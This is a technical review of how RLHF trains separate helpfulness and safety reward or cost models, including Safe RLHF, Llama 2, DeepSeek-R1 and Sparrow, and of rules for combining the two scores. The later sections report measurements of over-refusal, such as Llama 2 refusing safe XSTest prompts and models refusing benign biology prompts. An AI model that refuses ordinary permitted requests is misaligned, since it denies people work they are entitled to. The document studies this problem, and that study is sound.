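Conflict seems much rarer in medicine. In 5,162 clinical comparisons from *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answer was rated less harmless than the rejected one in only 4.0 per cent, equally harmless in 42 per cent and more harmless in 54 per cent. Conflict is probably more common than this for chat assistants in general. A wrong answer to a clinical question tends to be both unhelpful and dangerous, whereas the BeaverTails prompts come from attempts to provoke harmful answers. The clinical comparisons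 also recorded an overall preference, which may already have reflected safety.

### Training on one question or two

Annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF also gave the same answers a single overall preference, so Ji and colleagues could compare the two kinds of label in training. They started from three small Alpaca models (Llama models fine-tuned to follow instructions) and used ordinary RLHF with the single preferences and Safe RLHF with the separate ones. The table shows how often each trained model beat its starting point, and includes Safe RLHF runs on the older BeaverTails data.

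| Starting model | BeaverTails, two questions | PKU-SafeRLHF, one question | PKU-SafeRLHF, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca1 | 76.8 / 83.7 | 81.4 / 86.1 | 87.3 / 86.5 |
| Alpaca2 | 78.7 / 63.8 | 84.3 / 88.6 | 87.4 / 94.0 |
| Alpaca3 | 74.9 / 77.1 | 82.5 / 86.8 | 87.8 / 92.5 |

*Win rates in per cent for helpfulness / harmlessness, from Ji and colleagues.*

Within PKU-SafeRLHF, labels from two separate questions beat labels from a single question in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. But the single-question labels from PKU-SafeRLHF beat the two-question labels from BeaverTails in all six, once by almost 25 points. PKU-SafeRLHF is the newer dataset, and its answers come from more recent models and fewer of them are garbled. These or other differences between the datasets apparently mattered more than the number of questions.

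The smaller advantage within PKU-SafeRLHF is also hard to attribute to the labels, because the training method changed with them. The single-question runs used one reward model and an ordinary algorithm, while the two-question runs used a reward model, a cost model and a constrained algorithm.

The same problem affects an experiment in BeaverTails, where Ji and colleagues had annotators rank answers by a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. With GPT-4 as judge, the resulting policy beat its starting model 65.07 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 68.64 per cent on harmlessness, while Safe RLHF reached 85.57 and 82.57 per cent. The researchers attribute the gap to the ambiguity of the mixed labels. That is plausible given the agreement figures, but the algorithm could explain some of the gap.

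Training one pooled model on the separate labels would help distinguish the two explanations. If it did nearly as well as the two separate models, the benefit would come mainly from asking better questions, whereas a result no better than the single-question model's would point mainly to keeping the scores apart. Neither paper reports this experiment.

### Llama 2's two mixtures

Meta's annotators for *Llama 2* wrote a prompt, then chose between answers from two variants of the model. They also graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. They produced 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Helpfulness and safety had separate guidelines, and annotators working on safety concentrated on adversarial prompts. The helpfulness and safety comparisons therefore mostly covered different prompts, as in HH-RLHF but not in BeaverTails.

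Safety annotators also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. In 18 per cent of the safety pairs, the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe. Both were safe in 47 per cent and both unsafe in 35 per cent. Meta excluded every pair in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed people would prefer the safer answer.

Some of the excluded choices were probably mistakes. In others, the annotator may have found the safe answer so evasive that the unsafe one seemed better. Meta excluded both kinds, which removed the clearest conflicts between helpfulness and safety from its safety data, and it doesn't report how many there were. The rule for ranking harmlessness in BeaverTails has a similar effect, but the dataset's separate helpfulness ranking still records what the annotator thought of the evasive answer.

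Meta used the four grades to give the reward models some information about the strength of a preference. It subtracted a margin m from the score gap in the usual loss:

L = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m).

With a larger margin m, the gap between the two answers' scores must be larger to reach the same loss. In the smaller of two versions Meta tested, m was 1 for a significantly better answer and fell in steps of a third to 0 for a negligible difference. These margins raised the helpfulness model's average accuracy from 62.5 to 63.0 per cent. Tripling them improved accuracy slightly more on clear preferences but reduced it on near ties.

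The two reward models had the same architecture and differed mainly in their training data. Meta trained the helpfulness reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons, together with samples from its safety comparisons and from open-source datasets. The data for the safety reward model was 90 per cent Meta safety comparisons and Anthropic harmlessness comparisons, and 10 per cent helpfulness comparisons.

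Meta found that this 10 per cent was especially useful on pairs in which both answers were safe, probably because the choice between two safe answers has a lot to do with helpfulness. Both reward models therefore learned from both kinds of comparison. In terms of the earlier calculation, Meta trained two pooled models with different values of w, the share of helpfulness labels.

| Test set | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
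|---|---|---|
| Meta safety, all pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Meta safety, significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 |
| Meta helpfulness, all pairs | 56.2 | 63.2 |
| Meta helpfulness, significantly better | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 74.7 | 71.0 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 55.4 | 72.0 |

*Accuracy in per cent, from Llama 2.*

On Meta's test sets, each model beats the other on its own criterion, the helpfulness model by 7.0 points and the safety model by only 1.7. Anthropic's specialist models did far worse than chance on the criterion they hadn't learned, but neither of Meta's models did. Meta's mixed training data probably explains much of this difference.

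Nearly half of the 1.7 points seems to come from an extra term in the safety model's loss rather than from the mixture. Meta added this term to teach the model to distinguish safe answers from unsafe ones, using the safety labels. In a separate test, the term raised average accuracy from 63.7 to 64.5 per cent. Without it, the safety model would have led the helpfulness model by about 0.9 points.

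The differences between types of pair matter more than the average, however. The safety model was right on 94.3 per cent of pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, but on only 56.9 per cent of pairs with two safe answers and 59.9 per cent of pairs with two unsafe ones. Weighting these figures by each group's share of the test gives 64.7 per cent, almost exactly the reported average. Most of the test therefore consists of pairs on which the model does little better than guessing.

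On pairs where annotators considered one answer significantly better, the safety model erred 5.7 per cent of the time and the helpfulness model 10.1 per cent. A developer worried mainly about serious failures might well train a second model for that reduction, even though the average error barely changes.

Meta suggested that the tension between helpfulness and safety could confuse a single model, which would have to recognise adversarial prompts as well as choose the better answer. Meta's reward-model results don't include a fully pooled baseline to test this. The closest substitute is the helpfulness model, which was about 63 per cent accurate on both of Meta's test sets. A pooled model with a well-chosen data mixture might come close to the two separate models on these averages.

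Even that result wouldn't show that pooling is harmless, because the test sets contain few of the cases in which two models should help most. Most of the safety prompts are adversarial, so a pooled model could often infer from the prompt which criterion applies. Meta also excluded the pairs in which annotators chose an unsafe answer over a safe one.

### Later practice

Developers still judge safety separately, though not always inside the reward model. Ji and colleagues note that Meta introduced Llama Guard 2 with Llama 3. This classifier labels prompts and answers as safe or unsafe, and developers can use it to filter what an assistant receives and produces. It can block a dangerous answer after training, but it doesn't by itself train the policy to write a better one.

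OpenAI kept separate helpfulness and safety scores when it trained GPT-5. Research that builds on Safe RLHF, including Li and colleagues' 2026 work, also uses a separate cost model. These examples show that the two-score design has remained in use since Llama 2, but they are too few to show how common it is.

OpenAI's evaluation also reintroduced a single overall judgement. Yuan and colleagues had human reviewers rate safety on four levels, from unsafe to safe, compare answers for helpfulness, and then judge which answer better balanced the two. The models trained with the new method did better on all three measures. Asking for the overall judgement as well as the separate ones lets a developer check how people weigh helpfulness against safety, which the separate labels don't record.

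## The cost model and the meaning of its zero

Once helpfulness and safety have separate scores, a developer can train the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm below a limit, as Safe RLHF does. This requires checking whether the policy is over the limit, so each answer's cost has to be meaningful on its own, not only relative to another answer's.

Comparison labels can't provide that, because they leave each prompt's zero arbitrary. Trained scores don't tend to settle around zero by themselves either. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced the RewardBench benchmark in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* and found that few of the reward models they examined had scores centred on zero.

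*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains its cost model on comparisons alone but still treats every answer scored above zero as harmful. Any statistical confidence that the policy respects this limit therefore applies to a largely arbitrary threshold.

### The cost loss

Dai and colleagues fix the zero with safety labels. Each training example contains two answers to one prompt, a comparison and a safety label for each answer. Here y_w is the answer that annotators ranked as more harmful, so "winning" is bad, and y_l is the other. The sign s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The loss for the pair is

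L = −log σ(C(y_w) − C(y_l)) − log σ(s_w · C(y_w)) − log σ(s_l · C(y_l)).

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to harm. It depends only on the gap between the two answers' costs, and it shrinks as the more harmful answer's cost rises above the other's. Each of the other two terms depends on the cost C of a single answer. For an unsafe answer the term is −log σ(C), which shrinks as the cost rises above zero. For a safe answer it is −log σ(−C), which shrinks as the cost falls below zero. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the first term unchanged but alter the other two, so the offset is no longer arbitrary.

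The added terms are comparisons too, as Dai and colleagues point out. Imagine that every prompt has a virtual answer y_0 lying exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and set its cost to 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator finds a real answer y more harmful than y_0 is

σ(C(y) − C(y_0)) = σ(C(y)).

The probability of the opposite choice is σ(−C(y)). An annotator who labels y unsafe has in effect picked y as the more harmful of the two, and one who labels it safe has picked y_0. If s is 1 for unsafe and −1 for safe, the probability in both cases is σ(s · C(y)), and the added term is its negative logarithm. Nobody has to write y_0, because the formula uses only its cost.

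The virtual answers replace each prompt's arbitrary zero with a shared one, but this shared zero is defined rather than measured. The loss assigns a cost of 0 to a borderline answer about fireworks and to one about drug doses, and nobody checks whether the two are equally harmful.

### How the loss moves one score

Suppose annotators label both the partial answer and the refusal that offers alternatives as safe, but rank the partial answer as more harmful. The cost model currently gives the refusal −1 and the partial answer 0.5, although a safe response should score below zero.

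The slope of each term determines how strongly it pushes the partial answer's cost. The comparison pushes the cost up by 1 − σ(1.5), or 0.18, which is weak because the model already ranks the two responses correctly. The safety label pushes it down by σ(0.5), or 0.62. The net push is 0.44 downwards, so a gradient step of size 1 moves the cost from 0.5 to 0.06. As the cost falls, the gap between the two responses narrows and the upward push grows. If the refusal's cost stays at −1, the two pushes balance when the partial answer's cost reaches −0.5. The partial answer then counts as safe but still has a higher cost than the refusal.

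Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the safety labels. As a prompt gets more answers, the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of labels. In their worked example, five answers are enough to push a safe answer's cost above zero.

That example counts each label once per answer, whereas Dai and colleagues' loss includes both labels with every pair. An answer that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times, once per comparison. When a safe answer's cost is exactly zero, each copy of its label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5, while each comparison with a safer answer, whose cost is negative, pushes it up with a strength of less than 0.5. A safe answer therefore can't end up above zero if the labels are consistent and every score can move freely.

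The objection holds in a weaker form when annotators disagree. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators label each of two answers safe, but 95 of 100 find answer A more harmful than answer B. Fitting the safety labels alone would give both answers a cost of −0.41, while fitting the comparisons alone would put A's cost 2.94 above B's. Minimizing the combined loss gives A a cost of about +0.22 and B about −1.13, so A counts as unsafe although most annotators called it safe. This is most likely to happen with contested answers, such as the partial answer about fireworks.

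### How accurate the scores are

Safe RLHF ran for three rounds, each with new answers, new labels and newly trained models. Dai and colleagues also trained a final pair of models on data from all three rounds and used this pair only for evaluation.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking | 78.13 | 75.73 | 77.32 | 73.95 |
| Cost model, ranking | 74.47 | 76.07 | 74.17 | 70.44 |
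| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62 | 84.54 | 85.88 | 85.83 |

*Test accuracy in per cent, from Dai and colleagues.*

The cost model's ranking accuracy of between 70 and 76 per cent is better than it looks, because annotators agreed with one another on only 66.53 per cent of the safety comparisons. If they split in the same proportion on every pair, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual annotator only about 79 per cent of the time.

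The fall in classification accuracy after the first round matters more for the constraint. From the second round onwards, researchers attacked the policy and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. The policy had also become safer, so fewer of its answers were blatantly harmful. Both changes probably made the later answers harder to classify, and the cost model put about one in seven on the wrong side of zero. A wrong score close to zero hardly changes the average cost, but one far from zero can change it a lot, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish between them.

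Dai and colleagues also tested whether the cost model needs comparisons. When they used the raw output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, the resulting policy improved much less on harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4. In their account, comparisons give the policy a direction in which to improve, while safety labels show whether it has exceeded the limit. A classifier trained only on safety labels learns little about which of two unsafe answers is worse. The labels are still necessary, because without them the cost has no meaningful zero and the algorithm has no basis for determining when to adjust the multiplier, the weight on cost.

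This was one experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, and a better classifier might have narrowed the gap.

### Whether a score of +2 always means the same harm

If safety labels were the only training data, a cost of +2 would mean that about 88% of annotators (σ(2) ≈ 0.88) would call the answer unsafe. This would hold for every prompt, as long as annotators follow the same guide. Like a score gap, though, the cost measures how much annotators agree, not how much harm the answer could do. Nearly everyone recognises a racial slur as unsafe, so an answer containing one might score +4. An answer that recommends a fatal drug dose would score only about +1.1 if a quarter of annotators failed to notice the danger. The slur would then count for much more than the fatal dose under a limit on average cost.

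The comparison term distorts the cost even when it is read as a measure of agreement, as in the example of answers A and B. Zero therefore means roughly the same thing across prompts, but +2 doesn't represent a fixed amount of harm.

Li and colleagues point out that in many control tasks a few disasters account for most of the harm, and comparisons show that a disaster is worse but not how much worse. Suppose nine answers have a true cost of −1 and a tenth has a true cost of 20. The true average is 1.1, which exceeds a limit of zero. If the model scores the disaster at only 3, the estimated average is −0.6 and the policy appears to comply. In one simulated robot task with a cost limit of 40, a policy trained with the standard kind of cost model reached a true cost of 50.8.

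Their remedy, a "dead zone", changes the term for an unsafe answer to −log σ(C − δ), which pushes the answer's cost well above zero instead of just past it. During training, the algorithm adjusts δ so that the share of cases the model scores as unsafe matches the share that people label unsafe. In the same robot task, the true cost fell to 37.5. In their small language-model test, the harmlessness win rate was 5.6 points higher than under Safe RLHF.

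The robot results are the better evidence, because the simulator provides a true cost to check against. In those experiments, too large a δ made the robots overcautious. δ is also the same for the slur and the fatal dose, so the dead zone makes the model more cautious about unsafe answers in general but adds no information about which of them are worst.

### A margin over a reference model

Huang and colleagues avoid the need for a zero. They require the new policy to beat a reference model's average safety score by a margin b, with both averages taken over the same prompts:

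E_π[g(x, y)] − E_ref[g(x, y)] ≥ b.

Here g is a safety score, so higher is safer. If every score for a prompt x rises by f(x), the averages for the new policy and the reference model rise equally, and the difference between them stays the same. In the fireworks example, the reference model gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time and has an average safety score of 0, so a margin of 1 requires the new policy to average 1. Adding 5 points to every score raises the reference model's average to 5 and the required average to 6, so the same policies pass.

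Huang and colleagues prove that this tolerance extends to imperfect learned models. They measure a model's error on the difference between its scores for two answers to the same prompt, so an offset that depends only on the prompt doesn't count as an error. Under their assumptions, small errors in these differences cause the trained policy to miss its safety margin by only a correspondingly small amount.

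They also tried margins from −1.4 to 5.4 on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, and the safety improvements came close to the predicted ones. The released Safe RLHF cost model, with its sign reversed, supplied both the training signal and the safety measurement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method can hit a chosen target, but it provides little evidence about whether the target corresponds to real harm.

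The drawback of a margin is that the level of safety it requires depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference is the assistant trained on helpfulness alone, which gives the full fireworks answer 65 per cent of the time. Its average safety score is about −1.7, so a margin of 1 requires an average of only −0.7. A policy could meet that while giving the full answer 35 per cent of the time and the partial answer otherwise. If the reference model is already safe, a policy might be able to meet the same margin only by over-refusing. Meeting the margin shows that a policy scores as safer than the reference, but a developer still needs someone to judge individual answers to know whether it is safe.

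### Criticisms of the learned scores

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words instead of meaning. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply is that it can't realistically be done without a lockpick. The cost model gave this reply a cost of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, and gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

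Pandit and colleagues then had the Safe RLHF policy answer 1,000 prompts, and compared two cost models' classifications of the answers with those of human experts. The Safe RLHF cost model classified 94 answers as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The researchers' own model, a classifier trained on safety labels alone, classified 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The experts therefore agreed with about 91 per cent of each model's safe classifications, but the Safe RLHF model must have rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe.

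This result is strange because Safe RLHF trained that policy to keep its average cost below zero. The test prompts may have been so unlike the training data that zero no longer separated safe responses from unsafe ones, or the test may have differed from Safe RLHF's setup in some detail such as prompt formatting. The classifier also had an advantage, since its creators assembled both its 2,500 training examples and the test set. They labelled any information with a possible malicious use as unsafe, whatever the user's intent.

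In human comparisons, the policy trained with this classifier had a 59 per cent win rate against Safe RLHF on harmlessness. That seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that a classifier makes a worse cost signal. But Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, and they leave separating the two effects to future work. They also acknowledge that a binary label doesn't capture how severe a harm is.

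In RewardBench, an older, independent test of how models rank answers, the released model, known as the Beaver cost model, scored 59.8 per cent overall in 2024, where guessing would score 50. The overall figure is a little unfair because Lambert and colleagues included chat and coding tasks, which a cost model was never meant to judge. In the more informative safety results, the model ranked a refusal above a dangerous answer 99 per cent of the time, but it ranked the helpful answer first on only 35.2 per cent of the XSTest prompts that look alarming but are harmless.

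That fits the complaint about alarming words. However, RewardBench records only which answer scores better, not whether either score is above or below zero. If the helpful answer and the refusal both have costs below zero, scoring the refusal better does less damage, because either answer helps the policy stay within the limit.

Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object to fitting reward and cost models at all, because each can misrepresent what people want, a problem they call "double misspecification". A faulty reward model makes the assistant less useful, but a misplaced zero in the cost model can make an unsafe policy appear to satisfy its safety constraint.

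Their algorithms use human feedback directly during training. People compare pairs of conversations on helpfulness and harmlessness, and also judge whether single conversations are harmful. As in Safe RLHF, judging a single conversation is equivalent to comparing it with a virtual conversation exactly on the limit. If a sigmoid converts a conversation's distance from the limit into the probability that a person calls it harmless, a conversation that 88 in 100 people call harmless lies 2 units on the safe side.

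Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge, but people must give feedback throughout training, and the formula linking harmlessness to verdicts must be known in advance. The method removes the errors of two fitted networks, but it doesn't make the units more meaningful, because they still reflect how many people agree.

### Grading severity directly

A developer could instead define a scale of harm, which could in principle put the fatal dose above the slur even if fewer people notice the dose. In OpenAI's evaluation of its safe-completion training, Yuan and colleagues had a reasoning model grade answers on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combines the worst plausible harm with its likelihood. They found that the failures of models trained this way tended to be less severe than those of models trained to refuse. They used the scale to measure the results, not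 as a cost in a constraint.

Training can account for degrees of harm by using rubrics, which break a judgement into specific checks. *ShieldVLA* (2026) applies rubrics to models that control robots from images and instructions. One check scores how much of the camera's view an obstacle fills, and each check has a weight from 1 to 5. When the total cost is wrong, developers can find the check responsible and edit it without changing the others. *RUBAS* (2026) uses rubric-based rewards to train AI agents that operate software tools. On three models, both baselines with coarser rewards degenerated, and RUBAS had the lowest average risk of the methods that didn't.

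A rubric could make a score of +2 mean the same amount of harm on two prompts, but only if its weights are right. In *ShieldVLA*, the weights reflect the designers' prior beliefs about how much each check contributes to a real safety violation. Explicit weights let readers see and dispute the relative severity assigned to different harms, which would otherwise be inferred from how often annotators agree.

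## Rules for combining two scores

Reinforcement learning needs one score for each answer, but separate helpfulness and safety models produce two. Safe RLHF handles this by limiting the average harmfulness score of the policy's answers. With other methods, developers use a fixed formula, called the combination rule, to combine the two scores for each answer, and train the policy to maximise the result.

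The rules differ mainly in their exchange rate, which is how much helpfulness score a rule gives up for one more unit of safety score. Suppose a rule gives an answer with helpfulness h and safety s the reward R(h, s). Small changes in the two scores change the reward by

dR = (∂R/∂h) dh + (∂R/∂s) ds.

Setting dR to zero picks out the trades that leave the reward unchanged, so the exchange rate is

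−dh/ds = (∂R/∂s) / (∂R/∂h).

The exchange rate between a helpfulness score h and a safety score s is the number of points of helpfulness that one point of safety is worth. For a weighted sum, h + k·s, the rate is k for every answer. For a product, h × s, it is h/s, which differs from answer to answer. A switch uses one score and ignores the other, so the rate is unlimited when it uses the safety score and zero when it uses the helpfulness score.

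The table applies these rules to the four fireworks answers, with new invented scores between 0 and 1. The switch, Meta's rule for Llama 2, uses the safety score if Meta has tagged the prompt as risky or if that score is below 0.15. Otherwise, it uses the helpfulness score.

| Answer | h | s | h × s | h + 0.2s | h + 10s | Switch, tagged prompt | Switch, untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
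| Full answer | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | **0.92** | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Partial answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.54** | 0.78 | 9.6 | 0.9 | **0.6** |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | **10.4** | **1.0** | 0.4 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 10.1 | **1.0** | 0.1 |

*The highest reward in each column is in bold. The switch columns omit a later rescaling that doesn't affect the order.*

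Three of the four answers each come first under at least one rule, and the flat refusal ties for first under one. With a weighted sum, the full answer wins if k is below 0.375, the partial answer if k is between 0.375 and 2, and the refusal with alternatives if k is above 2. The flat refusal can't win at any weight above zero, because the refusal with alternatives is just as safe and more helpful.

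The product's exchange rate is 9 for the full answer, 0.67 for the partial answer and 0.1 for the flat refusal. Raising the full answer's safety by 0.01 would justify losing about 0.08 of its helpfulness, while the same gain for the partial answer would justify losing less than 0.01. It seems reasonable for the rate to be highest for answers that are helpful and dangerous, but the exact rate is still a choice. A developer could use h × s⁴ instead, which has four times the exchange rate and puts the refusal with alternatives narrowly ahead of the partial answer. Those two answers would also fall in that order under the plain product if a stricter grader gave the partial answer 0.65 for safety instead of 0.9.

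### What the rules need from the scores

The scale and zero point of the scores are arbitrary, but they can affect how responses rank. Under a sum, adding a constant to every helpfulness score for a prompt doesn't change the ranking, but doubling the scores can, because it halves the relative weight on safety. Under a product, doubling the scores has no effect on the ranking, but adding a constant can change it. For example, if every helpfulness score in the table rose by 2, the refusal with alternatives would overtake the partial answer.

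Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores requires a meaningful zero on both scales, which comparison labels don't provide. Raw Bradley-Terry scores can also be negative. An answer that scored −1.5 for helpfulness and −3 for safety would receive a reward of +4.5, so a policy trained on the product of raw scores could learn to give unhelpful and unsafe answers.

A sum instead needs both scores in a common unit, and the weight converts between them. The weight also changes how far the policy moves from its reference model. In the table, raising k from 0.2 to 10 widens the gap between the best and worst rewards from 0.62 to 8.5, which weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward unless the developer rescales the rewards.

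Sums also rule out some compromises at every weight. Suppose the policy could give only the full answer, the flat refusal or a more revealing partial answer with a helpfulness of 0.6 and a safety of 0.4. The partial answer beats the full one only if k is above 1 and beats the flat refusal only if k is below 0.83, so no k makes it the winner. As k rises past 0.89, the highest-scoring response changes from the full answer to the flat refusal. The partial answer wins under the product, with a reward of 0.24 against 0.10 for the flat refusal. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a safety score of 0.4 is.

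### Llama 2's switch

Meta tagged the prompts in its training data that might draw unsafe answers. Its two reward models gave scores between 0 and 1, and the rule chose between them:

R = R_safety, if the prompt is tagged or R_safety < 0.15;
R = R_helpfulness, otherwise.

Meta then applied the logit to R to undo the sigmoid, and whitened the result by shifting and rescaling the scores to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. According to Meta, this made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty, which it subtracted last.

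Meta chose the 0.15 threshold to filter out unsafe answers. On its safety test set, the threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so for every 100 unsafe answers, it would catch 55, along with about 7 safe ones. The rule would reward the other 45 for helpfulness alone unless their prompts were tagged.

The threshold also means that a small change in the safety score can cause a large change in the reward. One of Meta's examples of disagreement between its reward models is an answer explaining how organisers set up a Ponzi scheme, a type of investment fraud. It scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness, so on an untagged prompt the rule would give it a reward of 0.98. With a safety score of 0.14, it would get a reward of 0.14 instead.

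Just below the threshold, the rule compares one answer's safety score with another's helpfulness score, although the two measure different things. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 would outrank a flat refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.10. In a milder case in the table, the full answer and the flat refusal tie at 0.1 on an untagged prompt.

On a tagged prompt, the rule gives no direct credit for helpfulness, so the two refusals tie and both score higher than the partial answer. In practice, the refusal with alternatives might well score higher than the other refusal, because Meta trained its safety reward model partly on helpfulness comparisons. Meta's safety guidelines also called for answers that explain the risks and then give further information where possible.

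### Over-refusal in Llama 2 and newer models

Meta tested the effect of safety data by training models on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples with varying amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples. As the safety data increased, average safety scores rose and average helpfulness scores stayed level. False refusals, Meta's term for over-refusals, rose from 0.006 to 0.05 per cent on ordinary helpfulness prompts and from 15 to 27 per cent on 210 harmless prompts written to look dangerous. The average helpfulness score did not reflect this problem, which affected only a narrow class of requests.

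One of Meta's examples asks what "sex in a pan", a dessert, tastes like. The model trained without safety data wrongly described a spicy Thai dish, and its answer scored 0.53 for safety and 0.18 for helpfulness. The model trained with all the safety data warned the user against sexual activity with pans, and its answer scored 0.92 for safety and 0.07 for helpfulness. If the prompt had a tag, Llama 2's switch would use the safety scores, and the warning would rank higher by a wide margin. Without a tag, the switch would use the helpfulness scores because both answers are above the safety threshold, and the wrong but harmless description would rank higher.

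Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) measured the problem from outside Meta in *XSTest*. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model 250 safe prompts and labelled its replies by hand. With Meta's original system prompt, the model fully refused 38 per cent of the prompts and partially refused another 21.6 per cent. In one partial refusal, it declined to discuss "killing time" at an airport but then suggested ways to pass the time. It fully refused 24 of 25 questions that used alarming words but were safe in context, such as how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*.

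Without the system prompt, the same model fully refused 14 per cent and partially refused 15.6 per cent. About half of the over-refusal therefore came from a paragraph of instructions that Meta later deleted. The researchers attribute the rest to oversensitivity to certain words. Nobody appears to have trained Llama 2 with a different combination rule, so it isn't clear how much the switch contributed.

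OpenAI's GPT-4 did better, fully refusing 6.4 per cent of the same prompts and partially refusing 2 per cent. A small model from Mistral refused almost nothing, but it also complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Adding a system prompt with safety instructions reduced its unsafe behaviour but raised its full refusals of safe prompts from 0.8 to 9.6 per cent.

These results are now out of date. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that they wrote refusals to only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts. Newer models still over-refuse on harder tests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,319 harmless prompts, Claude Opus 5 wrote refusals to 6.2 per cent, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4 per cent before the model could finish an answer.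 Nearly three-quarters of its apparent over-refusals therefore came from the classifier, and a better combination rule in training wouldn't change those.

Over-refusal also remains common in some specialist fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97 per cent of biology research prompts, and 92 per cent of those the benchmark classes as benign, while Mistral Large 3 refused fewer than 1 per cent.

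### DeepSeek-R1's two datasets

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simpler switch for its reasoning model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers, after having an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair four times and keeping only pairs with a clear difference. It trained the safety reward model on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled safe or unsafe on its own instead of being compared with another.

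Every general prompt in reinforcement learning belonged to either the helpfulness dataset or the safety dataset, and only that dataset's reward model scored the answers. This rule, unlike Llama 2's, had no threshold to catch a dangerous answer to a prompt in the helpfulness dataset. With the scores in the table, the full answer would score highest if the fireworks request were a helpfulness prompt, and the two refusals would tie if it were a safety prompt.

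DeepSeek's training algorithm largely removes the effect of the scores' arbitrary zero point and scale. For each prompt, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Each answer receives only one of the two scores, so the rule doesn't have to weight one against the other. The balance between helpfulness and safety depends on how many prompts each dataset contains and on who decides which dataset a borderline prompt joins.

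If all the answers in a safety prompt's group are safe, their scores will be nearly equal, and dividing by the standard deviation will magnify the small differences that remain. A safety model that slightly favours refusals could then push the policy quite strongly towards them, although nobody decided that a refusal was better.

DeepSeek also used its helpfulness model to score only the final answer, and its safety model to score both the answer and the reasoning before it. Scoring the reasoning for safety discourages harmful content there, but it may also discourage useful thought about risk. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) argues that a model trained to avoid thinking about risk may refuse requests it could have answered safely and helpfully. The paper proposes rewarding a model both for exploring risky interpretations of a request in its reasoning and for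 returning to a safe final answer.

On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 risky questions, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 per cent and rejected 5.6 per cent. With DeepSeek's external filter added, 8.5 per cent of answers were unsafe and 27.3 per cent were rejections. As with Claude Opus 5, much of the final balance between safety and helpfulness came from outside the trained model. Some of these rejections may have been appropriate, since the questions were meant to probe risks.

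The company did set explicit weights in its evaluation. When it tested the model in 50 languages, it gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer. Attempting an answer therefore has a higher expected score than rejecting the question only if the chance of an unsafe answer is below 20 per cent.

### Weighted sums in practice

DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), combined the scores of two models, using a sum and a product for different purposes. One model scored how much people would prefer an answer, and the other estimated the probability that Sparrow had broken each of a list of rules, such as a ban on giving medical advice.

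When Sparrow chose among eight candidate replies to show a user, it multiplied the two kinds of score:

σ(preference score − average preference score) × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)^(1/n).

Here qᵢ is the probability that the reply follows rule i. The sigmoid puts the preference score between 0 and 1, which avoids multiplying negative numbers. The exponent 1/n takes the geometric mean of the rule scores, so a single violation lowers the result surprisingly little. With 20 rules, a reply that is 99 per cent likely to break one and certain to follow the rest still gets 0.79 for the rules, so it can beat a fully compliant reply with a moderately lower preference score.

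For reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the rule scores, divided this average and the preference score by their respective running standard deviations, and added the results. They normalised the scores because the two models had different output ranges. In the original units, one point of rule score counts for as many points of preference score as the preference score's standard deviation divided by the rule score's. If the rule score's standard deviation halves as the policy learns to comply, each point of rule score counts for twice as much, so equal weights on normalised scores don't keep the trade-off fixed.

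Training on the preference score alone made Sparrow's answers more popular but also made it break rules more often under adversarial questioning. Adding the rule score and adversarial conversations reduced the rule-breaking, and combining reinforcement learning with choosing among eight replies gave the best results on both measures. The study didn't compare summing the two scores with multiplying them on the same task.

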